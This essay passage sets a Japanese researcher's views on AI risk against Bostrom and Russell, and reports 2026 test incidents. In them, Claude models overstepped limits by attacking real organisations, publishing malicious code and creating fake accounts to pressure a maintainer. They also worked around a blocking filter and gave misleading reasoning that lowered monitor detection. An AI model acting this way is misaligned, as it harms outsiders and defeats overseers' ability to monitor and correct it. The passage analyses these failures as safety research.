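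Kobayashi says the Pentagon promises in its documents that commanders and soldiers will make the final decision to attack and bear responsibility for it. He thinks the wording is abstract enough to allow weapons much more autonomy later. Even if the Pentagon keeps this promise, an officer with a few seconds to approve a target is in much the same position as the doctor who disagrees with her machine, but has far less time to think.

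## Where he and Western writers on AI risk part

Although Kobayashi dismissed Hawking and Musk, he shared some concerns with Western writers on AI risk. He and Russell both feared weapons that select their own targets, and both thought people might lose control of AI. They differed over how that would happen and what to do about it.

This is not a dispute between Japan and the West, since Ng, the source of the Mars comparison, works in America, and the five experts in NIRA's 2015 issue disagreed among themselves. Matsuo said that people would use AI as a tool and that it would never enslave them, and he wanted Japan to win the race to develop it. Tsukamoto, who thought AI might turn malevolent, wanted people to develop it through devices they wear, so that it would grow under the control of a human brain instead of separately on servers. Osamu Sakura, who studies science and society at the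 University of Tokyo, saw no reason to assume that AI would be hostile just because it surpassed people, as cars already do in speed. But he feared that a trivial slip involving AI could cause a major accident, which is close to Kobayashi's own worry.

Kobayashi spent most of his interview on industry and Japan's late start in deep learning, and discussed the dangers of AI only at the end. He made his fuller argument in 2017, well before ChatGPT, and may have changed his mind since.

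### How people lose control

In Kobayashi's account, people hand control to machines, and the machines do nothing to bring this about. A manufacturer removes the steering wheel, or a doctor gets used to signing whatever the machine recommends. The account doesn't depend on guesses about future technology, and the motive is easy to understand because the machine is often cheaper or better.

Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University describes a similar process in *AI による人の変容と安全保障についての考察* (2026), an article on how AI changes people. He points out that cars weaken our legs and calculators weaken our arithmetic, though people can still do more with these tools than without them. He thinks people lose more with language models. Summarising a long document takes reading and thinking, and the more those skills decline, the more people need the AI, until they leave everything to it.

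Russell shares this worry, and discusses human "enfeeblement" in *Human Compatible*. But he and Bostrom add a second way people could lose control, in which a capable system acts to keep it because the system can't reach its goal if someone switches it off. Kobayashi's view implies that people can take back what they gave away, though it may be expensive, while Bostrom and Russell's implies that the system may work against them when they try.

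In 2017 neither side had much evidence from real systems. More came in 2026 from tests of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

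The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem in July 2026. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI's testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

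Kobayashi describes people handing over a job and losing the ability to do it themselves. His account fits the start of these incidents, when people left the models to work alone, in Anthropic's cases for between 10 and 34 hours. But it doesn't cover the models' later attacks on outsiders whom nobody had asked them to attack.

Bostrom's account fits only in part. When Anthropic's researchers replayed part of the worst incident with a filter that blocked dangerous actions, Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the blocked action, a small example of a system working around an obstacle to its goal. But the model was trying to finish an exercise, and there was no sign that it was protecting itself or gathering power for later. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. Another model stopped its attack after identifying its target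 as real, although it continued in most replays.

Anthropic was judging its own products, so its reassurances deserve some caution, though it has given METR wide access to investigate independently. For now, the incidents are evidence that an agent can overstep its limits while pursuing a task people gave it, but not that any system has tried to keep people from regaining control.

### Unreadable reasons or wrong goals

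Kobayashi attributes the risk from AI mainly to its being a black box, because nobody can correct a system whose reasons nobody can follow. Bostrom and Russell attribute it to the system's goals. Even if the AI in Bostrom's paperclip factory explained its whole plan in plain language, the plan would still be terrible.

Kobayashi could fairly reply that the owners would read the printout and cancel the plan. On this view, a wrong goal is an ordinary engineering mistake that becomes dangerous when nobody can see it. That works while the owners can still intervene and the printout accurately shows the plan, and the second condition turned out to matter in 2026.

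Mythos 5 wrote out its reasoning in English as it worked, and repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had changed its view, after its researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model more readily acknowledged possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

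In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for AISI from simulated versions of its own incident. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

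Some of this supports Kobayashi. A doctor using a black box at least knows she has no explanation, whereas Mythos 5 gave a misleading one. Anthropic tested an automatic monitor on the record of the worst incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

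But the findings support Bostrom and Russell more. The model attacked even though it could state that people would get hurt. Its fault was that it gave too little weight to that harm. A perfect view of its inner workings would have helped people catch the fault, but would not have been a fix in itself. "Wrong goals" may still overstate the problem. People had set the goal of finding a hidden piece of data, and the model pursued it with too little regard for anything else. It resembled the paperclip factory in that respect, but clear enough evidence could still stop it.

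One of the other incidents looks more like Kobayashi's car at the roadworks. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model had misread the situation and recklessly hadn't checked. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

None of this shows how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. But an automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour, and any model that said it was in a simulation was right. The real incidents also all happened in tests where the model had been told to hack something.

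The history of Mythos 5's training gives Kobayashi a better argument than any he had in 2017. Anthropic trained two versions, one of them partly on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The company released the other, partly because employees found it much more usable and tests showed only a small difference in behaviour. It now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misconduct. People chose convenience over a safeguard they weren't sure they needed, much as Kobayashi would have expected, and the result was the kind of fault that worries Bostrom.

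### Whether a human with the final say is enough

Kobayashi's own cases suggest that the usual remedy, giving a person the final decision, may not work. His doctor has that authority but stops using it, and the Tesla driver could have braked at any moment. Bostrom's doubts concern the machine's behavior, since a system that can predict what its overseers will approve may show them only that.

Russell and three colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, worked on a partial answer in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). They imagined a machine that wants what a particular person wants but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to her, u, may be positive or negative. It can act at once, which is worth E[u], the average of the possible values. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can let her decide, and if she always allows good actions and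 stops bad ones, that is worth

E[max(u, 0)]

This is never less than either of the others, because she removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. A machine unsure of its goal in this way has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while asking her first is worth 6. If she misjudges a fraction e of both good and bad actions, asking is worth 6 − 10e. When she is wrong more than 40% of the time, the machine serves her better, by its own estimate, if it doesn't ask. If she approves everything, asking is worth 2, the same as acting without her.

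Kobayashi's example of the doctor is therefore a problem for Russell too. Once she signs everything, her veto protects nobody, and consulting her is useless even for a machine designed to benefit people. Russell's approach depends on people staying competent and attentive, and Kobayashi had good reasons to think that working alongside a reliable machine makes this harder.

Another difficulty is how much work AI now does. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out. No human staff could read that many, so the people who check on AI already depend on AI to pick out what they should look at. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team did notice unusual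 data transfers leaving its research systems, but the agents had already acted by then.

It may be better to have software monitor continuously and call in a person when something looks wrong, so that nobody has to pay constant attention. Anthropic's coding product has a filter of this kind, which asks the user what to do after it has denied three actions in a row. A person with the final say is still worth having, but she can't veto an action she isn't shown, so the arrangement depends on the filter detecting the problem. In Anthropic's tests on the 2026 incidents, the filter would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of those of an unreleased research model, whose attack looked much like a normal exercise.

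### Who should act

Kobayashi told NIRA in 2015 that the United Nations was trying to draw up a treaty against AI in weapons. In the English version, he says that it "will not possess binding force", which sounds like a legal point and would be odd to say of a treaty. In the Japanese original, he says that it lacks *effective* binding force (実質的な拘束力). He seems to have meant that a treaty wouldn't stop anyone in practice. He said the only course left was for each person to keep watch and apply the brakes.

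A few weeks after the interviews, Russell, Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They argued that these weapons need no rare materials, so once one major power developed them, they would become cheap and spread everywhere. This is a strong reason to want binding rules, because a country that gives up such weapons on its own may only put itself at a disadvantage, however watchful its citizens are.

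Still, Kobayashi's watchful individuals have achieved more than one might expect. Private campaigners did much to bring about the 1997 treaty against landmines. In 2018, protests by Google employees led the company not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. But people can only object to what they know about. The public had no realistic way to find out what Claude had done in Anthropic's tests until the company chose to publish it. Rules requiring disclosure would give watchful people the information they need.

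Kobayashi's pessimism about the treaty looks justified so far. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the convention's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be legally binding.

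Many governments wanted more than this. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block the rest. Tegmark, speaking for the Future of Life Institute, blamed that rule for what he called "an empty agreement".

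The deadlock shows how hard it is to get a treaty, but not whether one would work. In 1995 the same convention's members banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had regularly used them. The record on landmines is more mixed. Supporters of a ban gave up on consensus and wrote their treaty outside the convention. America, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states moved to leave because they feared Russia. Kobayashi could cite all of that, but most governments did give up landmines, and for many years few armies laid new ones.

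A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce than the ban on landmines. An inspector can count mines, but a software update could let a drone attack without the soldier's approval it used to need. Supporters could negotiate without the states that object, as the landmine campaigners did. They would still need a way to check the software, and the countries most likely to build the weapons would probably not join.
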